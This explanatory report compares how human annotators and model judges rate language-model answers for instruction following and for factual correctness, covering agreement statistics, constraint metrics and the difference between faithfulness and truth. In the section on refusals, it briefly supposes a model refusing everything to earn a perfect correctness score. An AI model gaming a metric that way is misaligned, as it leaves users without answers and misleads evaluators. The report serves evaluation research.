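# Rating AI answers for instruction following and for factual correctness, and why the two ratings diverge

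## How people rate a model's answer

People who evaluate the answers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rate qualities such as instruction following and factual correctness. An answer follows instructions if it does what the user asked, and it is factually correct if its claims are true. An answer can have either quality without the other, so a model often scores differently on the two. Developers use the difference to work out what is wrong with the model.

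An answer is the text a model produces in response to a prompt, the text a user sends it. The model builds the answer piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation of everything that came before. This basic procedure includes no step for checking facts or whether the answer meets the user's requirements, so someone else has to check both. Annotators are people who do this under written instructions.

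### One question and four answers

Take this request: "At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Everest? Answer in kelvin and state the pressure you assume."

Water boils when its vapour pressure equals the pressure of the air around it, so it boils at a lower temperature in the thin air on a mountain. In *Into Thick(er) Air?* (2020), Matthews, Perry and colleagues reconstructed the air pressure on the summit of Mount Everest from 1979 to 2019. The mean was 331 hectopascals (hPa), about a third of the pressure at sea level, and seasonal means ranged from 323 hPa in mid-January to 339 hPa in mid-August. Physiologists often use 337 hPa. The steam tables in Harvey's *Thermodynamic Properties of Water* (1998) list boiling points of 71 °C at 325.75 hPa and 72 °C at 340 hPa. Interpolating gives 71.8 °C (344.9 K) at 337 hPa and 71.4 °C (344.5 K) at the long-term mean pressure. The boiling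 point varies by about one kelvin with the seasons.

Four short answers cover the possible combinations.

| | Answer | Follows the instruction | Factually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "About 345 K, assuming an air pressure of 337 hPa." | Yes | Yes |
| B | "About 373 K, assuming an air pressure of 337 hPa." | Yes | No |
| C | "About 72 °C." | No | Yes |
| D | "About 100 °C." | No | No |

Answer B gives the sea-level boiling point in the right unit and includes a sensible pressure. Answer C gives the same temperature as A, but in Celsius and with no pressure.

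### Training models to do what people ask

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had learned only to predict the next piece of text. Such a model might answer a question, or it might continue with more similar questions. One remedy was instruction tuning, in which developers trained a model further on many tasks, each phrased as an instruction and paired with a good response. Another was to train the model on people's preferences between answers.

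*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used both example responses and rankings to train InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt, and a separate reward model learned to predict which output they would prefer. Finally, the GPT-3 model trained on the examples learned to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. Annotators preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

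Because a preference does not show which quality improved, the annotators also rated each output's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes/no questions about it. They marked whether the output failed to follow the correct instruction and whether it satisfied the constraints in the prompt, such as a maximum length, so instruction following could be measured separately from overall quality. For tasks where the output should have kept to a supplied text, they also marked whether it had made things up, which was labelled "hallucination". InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time on these tasks, and GPT-3 41%. This measures faithfulness to a source, which may itself be wrong. The researchers used a separate set of questions to test truth about the world.

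OpenAI gave annotators different written instructions at different stages for what to prioritize when helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness conflicted. While collecting training data, it told them to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". Ouyang and colleagues explain that putting those two first in training would have forced difficult design decisions, notably about when a model should refuse. They left those decisions to later work.

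Even the final instructions had an exception. Annotators were to rate the more helpful output higher if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and if the task did not seem high-stakes, like medical or legal advice. The exception does not apply to the Everest question, because B's error of 28 kelvin is not slight, so C ranks above B. Under the training rule the choice is less clear, because B meets both of the user's stated requirements but its wrong temperature is little help. Annotators therefore used one order of priorities when labelling InstructGPT's training data and a different one when evaluating the model.

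### The forms a rating takes

*Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment* (Kamoda, Asai and colleagues, 2025) classifies human ratings in two ways. A rating can be absolute (this answer gets a 2) or relative (this answer beats that one), and it can cover the whole answer or one aspect of it.

The simplest absolute rating is a yes or no. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers mark whether an output contained each of ten kinds of error, including factual errors and failures to meet a formatting or length requirement. A separate group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important.

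A yes-or-no rating suits a check like "is the temperature in kelvin?" better than it suits the truth of a long answer, which may contain a dozen claims, two of them false. For that reason, Kamoda and colleagues had annotators rate factuality from 0 (not accurate) to 3 (accurate), with an even number of steps so that no one could choose a middle score. They also gave annotators ten web pages per question to check claims against.

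In a pairwise choice, the annotator sees two answers and picks the better one. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that annotators often agree more when choosing this way than when giving absolute scores, because the task is easier. However, a pairwise choice doesn't measure how good either answer is. B follows the instructions better than D, but a single overall preference for B wouldn't reveal that both answers are false.

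Scores and direct choices are not interchangeable ways to rate answers. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores from 1 to 7, converted them into rankings, and compared those with direct choices between the same answers. The two disagreed in 58% of comparisons when people did the rating and in 59.4% when GPT-3.5-Turbo did. Many of these pairs were close calls, but the form of the question also seemed to change what people attended to. In some comparisons, annotators gave the denser answer a higher score but preferred the more accurate one when choosing directly. An evaluator who wants to know about correctness should therefore ask about it explicitly.

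Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) reached a similar view in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*. They hired experts in seven fields to choose between pairs of answers. The experts often disagreed, and their written reasons suggested that they gave different weight to completeness, accuracy and ease of reading. Xu and colleagues called overall preference judgments poorly defined and recommended rating aspects such as factuality and completeness instead.

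### Measuring agreement between annotators

If two annotators rate the same answer differently, at least one rating is a poor measure of the answer. Inter-annotator agreement measures how often annotators give the same rating. Its simplest form is a percentage. For example, the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus* that such percentages can overstate reliability because annotators sometimes agree by chance, especially when one rating is much more common than the other.

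Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. It compares the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement $P_e$ that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators judge whether each of 100 answers follows its instruction.

| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: yes | 90 | 4 |
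| First annotator: no | 4 | 2 |

The two raters agree on 92 of the 100 answers, so $P_o = 0.92$. Each says yes 94 times. If each had given that many yeses at random, both would say yes with probability 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836 and both would say no with probability 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036. The sum of these is $P_e = 0.8872$, so kappa is 0.0328 / 0.1128, or about 0.29. If the 92 agreements had split evenly into 46 yeses and 46 noes, kappa would have been 0.84.

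When nearly all ratings fall in one category, two raters can agree on most items and still have a low kappa, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 items for one attribute, yet kappa was 0.00. Kappa is always zero when one rater gives every item the same score and the other does not. Ratings of capable models are prone to this problem because most answers to easy requests will pass.

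Gwet's AC1, a popular alternative, has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories, the formula for chance agreement in *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) reduces to $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the overall share of yeses. In the example, chance agreement is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.1128, and AC1 is 0.8072 / 0.8872, or about 0.91. For the evenly split ratings, AC1 is 0.84, the same as kappa.

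*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites the statisticians Vach and Gerke, who point out that the two coefficients use different models of chance and so estimate different things. The 0.91 is therefore not a more accurate version of the 0.29. The low kappa in the example reflects real disagreement. Of the ten answers that at least one annotator objected to, both objected to only two. That should worry anyone who wants to find the failures, even though the annotators agreed on the other ninety.

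It is sensible to report several figures together, as *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) does with percentage agreement, kappa and AC1 for a task in which annotators judged most items correct. Verbal labels for these figures also need care. In a psychiatric diagnosis example from *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, the same ratings produced a kappa of 0.565, "moderate" on a common scale, and an AC1 of 0.757, "substantial" on that scale. The scale was made for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against applying it to AC1.

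Studies with more than two annotators can use Fleiss' kappa, or Krippendorff's alpha if some ratings are missing. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical. Xu and colleagues' experts reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.40 in economics and 0.65 in history. Among Hosking and colleagues' error types, agreement measured by AC1 was highest for refusals, at 0.94, and lowest for factual errors, at 0.64. Refusals are easier to identify than factual errors, which annotators have to check for.

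### Rubrics, reference answers and model judges

One way to get annotators to agree is to score answers with a rubric, a written list of criteria that specifies more exactly what to look for. In *ExecRubrics* (2026), each criterion carries points, which are negative for faults. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria that apply, divided by the total of the rubric's positive points.

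A rubric for the Everest question might give one point for using kelvin, one for stating a pressure, and two for a temperature that is right for the summit. As a fraction of the four points, answer A scores 1 and answer D scores 0. B and C both score 0.5, though a reader would need to fix them in different ways. Adding up the points hides this difference, which is visible in the scores for each criterion.

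Choosing how finely to grade each criterion involves trade-offs. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes yes/no checklists as easy to add up but coarse, and written critiques as expressive but hard to turn into a number. Scales with a description for each level fall between the two.

Evaluators may also supply a reference answer, a stored answer that they treat as correct. This makes checking quicker, but the comparison must be based on meaning. If the reference is "345 K at 337 hPa", an answer of "344 K, assuming 323 hPa" is equally correct according to the steam tables, but a program that compares wording would give it a lower score. Kamoda and colleagues found that ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference, correlated only weakly with people's ratings of long answers.

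The rater can also be a language model, known as a model judge. Model judges are attractive mainly because they cost less. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* estimates, to a rough order of magnitude, that a thousand human ratings cost $1,000 or more and take several days, while a thousand model ratings cost $10 to $50 and take a few hours. In one judge prompt, reproduced in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the judge is given a conversation, a list of yes/no criteria and two responses, and has to decide which response satisfies the criteria better or call a tie.

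In an early test of whether a model judges answers as people do, *UltraFeedback* (2023) compared the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4 with those of three human annotators on 400 pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with an individual annotator 59.7% of the time, where random choice would give 33%, and the annotators agreed with each other about as often.

How closely a model judge matches people can also depend heavily on the quality being rated. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compared a model judge with human reviewers on 30 pairs of texts. They agreed on which text followed the constraints better in 63.3% of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.544. They agreed on which was better written in 40.0%, with a kappa of 0.078, close to chance. The sample is small, but the gap is wide. When the researchers swapped the order of the two texts, the judge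 was more consistent on writing quality than on constraints, so a consistent judge may still disagree with people. The study did not test factual correctness, and a judge that does well on constraints would need a separate check against people before anyone relied on its ratings of factual correctness.

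## What it means to follow an instruction

When people say that an answer follows an instruction, they may mean that it meets the constraints, stays on topic, gives the asker what they wanted, or leaves nothing out. An answer can do some of these and not others, so two careful annotators can disagree about the same answer if they have different meanings in mind.

### Four things the phrase covers

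In the Everest question, the user asked for the boiling point of water on the summit, in kelvin, with the assumed pressure. "Water boils at a lower temperature on high mountains because the air is thinner" is on topic but gives no temperature. "About 72 °C, assuming 337 hPa" tells the user what they wanted to know but breaks a stated constraint by using the wrong unit. "Between 273 K and 373 K, assuming 337 hPa" is true and meets both stated constraints, but it misses the intent because nobody who asks this question wants a range that wide.

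Completeness matters most in open requests. In one exchange from *KIWI* (Xu, Lo and colleagues, 2024), a study of models as writing assistants, a researcher told a model to explain some examples of methods in detail, without saying how many, then complained that it had described only one.

Annotators can differ over what following an instruction means without noticing. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), people and a model judge rated how well texts followed short instructions. In 176 cases, people rated the relation between text and instruction as weak while the judge rated it as strong. In a typical case, the instruction was "Explain a belief" and the text defined the word "belief". The judge rated the text as relevant, while people thought it had failed to do the task. Once the researchers accounted for this pattern, people and the judge agreed about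 as well on instruction following as on the other qualities they rated.

The name of a criterion is a poor guide to which meaning annotators used. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) calls its criterion "relevance", which sounds like being on topic, but it told annotators to choose the response that better follows the instruction and to consider whether it addresses all of it. Anyone comparing two published scores has to read the question the annotators answered.

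The four meanings also differ in what the annotator needs to judge them. Almost anyone can see whether an answer is on topic, and a program can check some constraints. Judging intent requires guessing what the asker wanted. Judging completeness requires some idea of what a full answer would contain, which in a technical field means knowing the subject.

### Three scores for constraints

Researchers have focused mostly on constraints, because they can list them and check them one at a time. Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *INFOBENCH*, split 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. One instruction, which became eight questions, asked for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each starting with "CUSTOMER" and a number, with a two-sentence summary at the end. If even one review ran to two sentences, the question about length was marked no. A question was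 also marked no if the AI's answer contained no information relevant to it.

There are three common ways to turn such verdicts into a score. Suppose a model gives $m$ answers, answer $i$ has $n_i$ constraints, and $s_{ij}$ is 1 if answer $i$ meets constraint $j$ and 0 otherwise.

The constraint satisfaction rate (CSR) is the mean share of constraints met per answer:

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}s_{ij}$$

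The instruction satisfaction rate (ISR) is the share of answers that meet all their constraints:

$$\text{ISR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n_i}s_{ij}$$

The decomposed requirements following ratio (DRFR), which Qin and colleagues introduced, pools the constraints of all the answers and takes the share met:

$$\text{DRFR} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}s_{ij}}{\sum_{i}n_i}$$

*CFBench* (2024) contains the first two formulas, and *SciMIF* (2026) applies all three to scientific instructions. Here is a small case with three answers.

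| Answer | Constraints | Met | Share met | All met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | No |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | No |

CSR is (1.00 + 0.75 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.75. ISR is 1/3, or about 0.33. DRFR is 10/16, or about 0.63. DRFR is lower than CSR because it gives every constraint equal weight, and the third answer accounts for ten of the sixteen. If every request had the same number of constraints, the two would be equal.

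ISR falls quickly as requests add constraints. A model that meets each constraint with probability 0.9, independently of the others, will meet all of five constraints 59% of the time and all of ten 35% of the time. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports this kind of drop for constraints that a program can check, with models that met 45% of single constraints but might satisfy a whole request only 12% of the time. CSR or DRFR is therefore more useful for tracking gradual improvement, and ISR for users who need every requirement met. Only ISR counts answers, so it is the natural one of the three to compare with the share of answers that are factually correct.

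All three formulas give a trivial constraint as much weight as a vital one. *StructFlowBench* (2025) instead weights constraints by importance. *CFBench* gives an answer at least 0.5 if it meets all the primary requirements, and the score rises as it meets more of the secondary ones.

The names of these metrics are easy to confuse. In *CodeIF* (2025), "CSR" stands for "completely satisfaction rate", which other researchers call ISR. *ScopeIF* (2026) explains that the IFEval benchmark uses "prompt-level accuracy" for the share of answers that meet every constraint and "instruction-level accuracy" for the share of constraints met. Model comparisons often include IFEval scores, though the newest models were already close to the maximum by the time *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) appeared.

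These formulas account for truth only if whoever writes the list includes a question about it. Answer B to the Everest question, "About 373 K, assuming an air pressure of 337 hPa", scores 2 out of 2 on a list that covers the unit and the pressure. If someone adds "Is the temperature right for the summit?", it scores 2 out of 3. Both scores are called CSR. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed explicit intentions but not truthfulness.

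### How well people agree on it

Qin and colleagues also tested whether a checklist makes the judgement more reliable. Three experts rated five models' answers to 50 instructions, first with a single score from 1 to 5 and then with the yes-or-no questions. The researchers turned both sets of ratings into comparisons between models and measured the experts' agreement using Fleiss' kappa, which was 0.28 for the single score and 0.53 for the checklist.

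Some of that improvement may have had other causes. The experts always used the checklist second, after reading the answers. Qin and colleagues chose this order to keep the checklist from influencing the single scores, but it may have favoured the checklist. The single scale also combined different qualities. A 4 meant "mostly accurate and comprehensive", so an expert had to decide how much a factual slip should lower the score of a well-organised answer.

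*KIWI* is an older study of the same judgement in a realistic setting. Fifteen people with research experience in language processing worked through 78 research questions with each of three models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The model drafted an answer from passages of relevant papers. The researcher then asked for changes, such as more information or a shorter text, and rated each revision as good, neutral (it partly followed the instruction) or bad. The researchers rated 1,260 revisions in total, and they rated 59% of GPT-4's as good, compared with 27% of Llama 2's.

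For 65 of the instructions, a second person also rated the revision. When neutral and bad ratings were merged, the two people's ratings matched 80% of the time. That is respectable, given that the second rater had to infer the purpose of an instruction the first rater had written. GPT-4, acting as a judge, matched the original ratings 63% of the time, or 68% when given ten examples. Always choosing the more common label would have matched 53% of the time.

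The annotators in *KIWI* rated whether they had got the changes they asked for, using their own judgement and no detailed guideline. They could check facts but did not have to, because Xu and colleagues regarded faithfulness as an "important but orthogonal research direction". A revision rated good may therefore contain false claims.

Skopek, Aralikatte and colleagues (2023) studied summaries in *Towards Better Evaluation of Instruction-Following*. They took 100 documents, including emails, news stories and reviews, and had GPT-4 write three instructions for each. Three models each answered every instruction, giving a dataset of 900 answers called riSum. At least three annotators rated each answer, first on whether it followed the instruction, yes or no, and then on how well, from 1 to 5. Depending on the model, 81% to 94% of the yes-or-no ratings were yes.

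Krippendorff's alpha across the whole dataset was 0.54 for the yes-or-no question and 0.11 for the scale. The two figures use different measures of the distance between ratings, so the size of the gap means little, but 0.11 is not far above chance. The rating guidelines may explain the low agreement on the scale. The yes-or-no question covered format and whether the answer addressed the focus of the instruction, while a 5 on the scale also required the summary to capture all the main points and be concise and accurate. Two annotators could agree completely about what was wrong with a summary and still give it different scores. Skopek and colleagues suggest rating factuality and other qualities separately.

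Both studies used models that are now long out of date, so their success rates don't describe current models, but their findings about people may have held up better. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used four sets of human choices between answers to test 25 open models as judges, each with 15 ways of prompting. In three of the sets, people agreed with each other 81%, 90% and 95% of the time. From the fourth, Liu and colleagues kept only cases with full agreement.

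In a separate comparison with one simple prompt, the best judge was a version of GPT-4o, which matched the human choices 85.7% of the time on average. More elaborate prompts from three popular benchmarks did worse than the simple one. The judges also did much worse on some sets than others, averaging 81% on the ordinary part of a collection called LLMBar and 60% on its adversarial part. According to *MCJudgeBench* (2026), LLMBar shows that differences in style can mislead judges even when the more polished answer follows the instruction less well.

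More recently, researchers have asked people to judge one constraint at a time. For *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), two experts checked 250 responses, and their agreement score was 0.94. The score between the experts and GPT-4o-mini, a small model used as a judge, was 0.82. For *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) recruited 22 students and had two of them judge each response independently. Cohen's kappa was 0.67 at first and 0.87 after annotators cross-checked the judgements.

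Wen and colleagues then gave the same task to model judges. The best of them, Gemini 3 Pro, recognised met constraints nearly as well as people did, with an F1 score of 0.91 against 0.92. F1 is high only if a judge finds most of the relevant cases and raises few false alarms. On broken constraints, Gemini scored 0.68 against 0.74 for people, and the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored only 0.50. Because answers met about three quarters of the constraints, a lenient judge can agree with people most of the time and still miss many failures.

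Agreement seems to be higher when the question is narrower. However, these studies used different texts and statistics, and only the *INFOBENCH* experiment compared two kinds of question on the same answers. The high figures also come from requests that suit the method. Wen and colleagues removed instructions that were ambiguous or needed highly specialised knowledge, and people would probably agree less on those.

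### Whether a false answer can follow an instruction

In the first table, Answer B counts as following the instruction even though it gives a false temperature. Some evaluators would object because they use a truth-inclusive definition of following, under which a false answer to a factual question fails. Under a truth-neutral definition, such an answer can pass.

The case for the truth-inclusive definition runs as follows.

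1. An answer follows an instruction only if it does what the instruction asks.
2. A factual question asks for a true answer. Someone who asks for the boiling point on Everest wants to know the boiling point, and a plausible number in kelvin is no substitute.
3. A false answer does not provide this.
4. So a false answer to a factual question does not follow the instruction.

The second premise is questionable. It is right about what the user wants, but attempting a task is different from succeeding at it. A student who makes an arithmetic mistake while solving an equation has done the exercise and got it wrong, whereas one who writes an essay about equations hasn't done the exercise at all. Teachers treat these as different kinds of failure, but the truth-inclusive definition counts both as failures to follow the instruction.

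The case for the truth-neutral definition is this.

1. Whether an answer follows an instruction depends on how it matches the request in topic, form and apparent purpose.
2. A reader can judge that match without knowing the facts.
3. Answers A and B differ only in the number they give, so they match the request equally well.
4. A follows the instruction, so B does too.

Judging whether an answer follows an instruction can require checking facts. If someone asks for three noble gases and the answer is "helium, neon and oxygen", a reader needs some chemistry to see that oxygen does not belong. *REIFE* includes a similar case, a request for the most common word in a sentence. One answer names three words that each appear twice, and the other says that "humans" appears twice, when it appears once. The second answer looks like what the user wanted, and a reader has to count the words to see that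 it is wrong.

A small change to the annotator's task fixes most of this. The annotator assumes that everything the answer says about the world is true, then asks whether the answer would give the user what they requested. Answer B passes because, if water did boil at 373 K on the summit, that would be the information requested. The list with oxygen also passes, and its error is recorded under factual correctness. The sentence about thin air on high mountains fails because, even if it is true, it gives no temperature. The annotator must still check the answer's own form, for example by counting the words when a model says that its reply is under fifty words.

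The two arguments start from different definitions of following, so neither refutes the other, but the choice of definition affects measurement. Under the truth-inclusive definition, a false answer to a factual question cannot follow the instruction, so the share of answers that follow can never exceed the share that are correct. Answer B then gets the same two marks as answer D, "About 100 °C", and readers of the results can't distinguish a model that doesn't do what was asked from one that does but gets its facts wrong. The truth-inclusive definition is reasonable for a single overall score, but comparing two separate scores requires the truth-neutral one.

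People can apply the truth-neutral definition in practice. One user in *PRIMEAPE* asked for the name of Chris Tucker's first film. One response answered *House Party 3*, and the other answered *Friday* but then contradicted itself with *Panther*. The annotator rated the two equal on relevance and preferred the first on truthfulness. Splits of this general kind are fairly common. In 225 of 2,205 comparisons (10.2%), the annotator preferred one response on one specific criterion and the other response on another. The criteria also included naturalness and safety, so not all of these splits involve truth. Only one annotator labelled each pair, so it is unknown how often a second person would have drawn the same distinction.

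*HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for instruction following, also counts factual correctness. Annotators chose the response that followed the instruction better, but their guidance listed five things to consider: whether the response precisely follows the instruction, whether it is helpful, whether its language is natural, whether it is accurate, and which response they prefer on taste. In one worked example for the model judge, the task is to average five numbers, and the correct result is 4.8. One response gives 5 and the other 4.75, and the guidance ranks the second higher because it is closer.

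Four people rated each of 1,752 pairs of responses. One person's choice matched the majority of the other three 67.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for random choice. Agreement ranged from 59.5% on open questions to 74.3% on reasoning about numerical data, where a response is more plainly right or wrong. These ratings are a sensible way to find out which response people prefer overall, but a bad way to compare instruction following with factual correctness. A model that learns more facts will score higher on "instruction following" without getting any better at following instructions, so any difference between the two scores will look smaller than it is.

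### Refusals, false premises and other hard cases

Some responses are hard to classify under either definition. The table shows how an evaluator could label them under the truth-neutral definition, taking the asker's intent into account.

| Request | Response | Follows | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Why does water boil at a higher temperature on Everest than at sea level?" | Invents a reason | Yes | No |
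| The same | Says that it boils at a lower temperature, and explains why | Yes | Yes |
| The original Everest question | Says that water cannot boil there, so the question has no answer | No | No |
| The original Everest question | "I can't help with that." | No | Nothing to rate |
| "Is 500 mg a safe dose?" | "Of which medicine, and for whom?" | Yes | Nothing to rate |
| "Give two wrong options for a quiz question on the boiling point on Everest." | "300 K and 373 K" | Yes | Yes |
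| The original Everest question | Answer A, plus a true sentence about cooking at altitude | Yes | Yes |

**False premises.** The first request assumes something untrue. Under a literal reading of the truth-inclusive definition, no answer can follow it, because there is no true explanation of something that does not happen. Defenders of that definition can reply that the user wants the truth about boiling at altitude, so a correction follows the request and an invented reason does not. Under the truth-neutral definition, an invented reason passes, but a correction passes only if the annotator considers the purpose of the question. Annotators who go by the wording alone will rate the invented reason above the correction, so their guidelines need to state that a correction counts as following the request, though a bare "It doesn't" is incomplete.

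Annotators can judge whether a reply follows an instruction without knowing whether it is true, except when the reply says that the question rests on a mistake or has no answer. A model could reply this way to any question, and the reply would pass if annotators assumed it was true. In a real-use example from the riSum study, an email said that an agreement was meant to move equipment to a particular entity, but when asked for the agreement's purpose, GPT-3.5 answered that it was "not specified". Annotators should therefore check the facts before giving credit for such replies, which are worth labeling separately so that they can be counted apart from the rest.

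**Refusals.** Under both definitions, a refusal does not follow the instruction. Correctness is harder to rate because a bare refusal makes no claim about the subject. Marking refusals as incorrect makes a cautious model look ignorant, while marking them as correct lets a model get a perfect correctness score by refusing everything, so it is better to count them separately. The "No" in the table does not mean that the model was wrong to refuse, because a developer may want it to turn down a dangerous request. Mikhailov and colleagues told annotators to reject any pair that contained a refusal, while under Qin and colleagues' rule a refusal would fail every checklist question it did not address. The same model could therefore appear to follow instructions considerably better in the first kind of study than in the second.

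**Clarifying questions.** A question back to the user is neither true nor false, so the truth-inclusive definition does not handle it well. Whether it serves the user depends on the request. Nobody can say whether 500 mg is safe without knowing the medicine, and a guess could do harm. The original Everest question, however, left the choice of pressure to the model, so asking which pressure to use would fail the task. A workable rule is that a clarifying question follows the instruction if a competent person could not have done the task without asking. It is unclear how well annotators would agree on that. Wen and colleagues removed ambiguous instructions and Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators rejected unclear ones, so their studies provide little evidence about the cases where asking is most useful.

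A user may ask for something untrue, such as a short story, a speech for the wrong side of a debate, or wrong options for a quiz. A strictly true response to such a request can fail to do what the user asked. The truth-inclusive definition therefore applies only to requests for information, which is all its second premise covers. For requests for something untrue, correctness applies to what the response presents as fact. In the quiz example, the response correctly implies that both options are wrong. Answering "345 K and 373 K" would be a mistake, because 345 K is the right answer.

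**Correct extras.** The guidance for *HREF*'s model judge includes a question about what type of rifle an AK-47 is. The judge is told to prefer a one-sentence answer to a long one with background on the rifle's reputation and uses, because the user did not ask for that background. Under a checklist like Qin and colleagues', the extra material would not lower the score unless one of the questions covered it. In *KIWI*, unrequested changes were the most common kind of failure. GPT-4 sorted the researchers' comments on 760 revisions they had rated neutral or bad, and put 31% in this category.

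Whether extra material counts against following an instruction depends largely on the kind of request. Someone who asks for a change to one paragraph expects the others to stay as they are, even without saying so. Someone who asks a question has usually set no such limit, and one more true sentence does little harm. Extras should count against instruction following if the request restricts scope or length, or if they make the answer hard to find. Even when neither applies, extras can lower the rating for factual correctness, because each added sentence brings claims that may be false.

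## What it means for an answer to be factually correct

An answer is factually correct if its claims are true according to the best available evidence. Evaluators seldom have time to check all of that evidence, so they compare the answer with a more convenient source, such as a stored reference answer or a document the model received. These comparisons measure different things, but researchers may report any of them as "correctness" or "factuality".

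### Four standards for one answer

Suppose an evaluator asks the Everest question, with "345 K at 337 hPa" as the reference answer. The model also receives a page from an imaginary climbing guide that gives the boiling point on the summit as 341 K, almost four kelvin too low. The model has to cite either the guide or the steam tables.

| Answer | Source cited | Agrees with the reference | True | Faithful to the guide | Supported by the cited source |
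|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "341 K" | Guide | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "345 K at 337 hPa" | Guide | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "344 K at 323 hPa" | Steam tables | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| "341 K" | Steam tables | No | No | Yes | No |
| "345 K at 337 hPa, half the pressure at sea level" | Steam tables | Yes | No | No | No |

The third answer disagrees with the reference because the reference contains only one of several correct answers. The last answer agrees with the reference if the evaluator compares the two figures and ignores the false remark that follows (the pressure is actually about a third of that at sea level). For any two of the standards, at least one answer in the table passes one and fails the other.

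Only the "True" column records factual correctness, but an evaluator sometimes needs the other columns. Someone who asks for a summary of the climbing guide wants the guide's figure, even though that figure is wrong, and someone who plans to check a claim needs a citation that supports it.

### Separating correctness from faithfulness

*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2023) was an early study in which people judged two of these standards separately. Four graduate students in language processing judged 1,800 responses from four models that are now long out of date. For 1,200 responses, they judged correctness, meaning whether the response was accurate and gave the user the information they wanted, and marked 961 (80%) as correct. For the other 600, they judged faithfulness, meaning whether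 the passage supplied to the model supported the response. The researchers then removed cases where the passage was irrelevant, which left 544 responses. The passage fully supported 85.3% of these, partly supported 9% and did not support 5.7%. Agreement was good on both questions, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.76 for correctness and 0.71 for faithfulness.

The two percentages come from different responses, so they can't be used to work out how often a response was correct but unfaithful, or faithful but incorrect. Adlakha and colleagues also define correctness differently from this report. Their definition includes satisfying the user's need, which partly depends on instruction following, and it covers only the part of the response that answers the question. If a model is asked for the capital of Canada and gives Ottawa along with its population, the population doesn't count towards correctness.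 They left such additional information to the faithfulness rating because it is hard to verify without a complete source of truth.

*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) later labeled the same text for both faithfulness and correctness, using 93,322 sentences from answers to Chinese search engine queries. One annotator marked whether each sentence was faithful to the supplied documents. A different annotator, who could see that label, then searched the web and reference works to decide whether the sentence was true. The annotators marked about 87% of the sentences as correct. Seeing the first label may have pulled the second annotator's ratings toward it, so hiding it would have given a cleaner comparison.

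In one case, a document stated that China's e-commerce law entitles a buyer to three to ten times the price if the seller fails to deliver. The model repeated this claim faithfully, but the annotator found that the claim contradicted the law. In another case, a model correctly stated the calories in ham sausage, although nothing in the documents supported the figure.

The opening example from Ma and colleagues is less clear. A document gives 1949 as the year *1984* was published, and the model answers that Orwell wrote it in 1949, when he wrote it in 1948. Ma and colleagues attribute the error to the model relying too much on a correct but misleading document. But the document doesn't include the year he wrote it, so the answer is unfaithful to the document as well as false. An annotator who reads quickly could easily miss this.

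Confusing faithfulness with factual correctness can change results a great deal. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define both for answers that an evaluator checks against a short reference. An answer is unfaithful if it makes any claim that the reference doesn't support. It is factually incorrect if any claim contradicts the reference or if any specific claim, such as a date or a name, is false. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference is therefore unfaithful but not factually incorrect.

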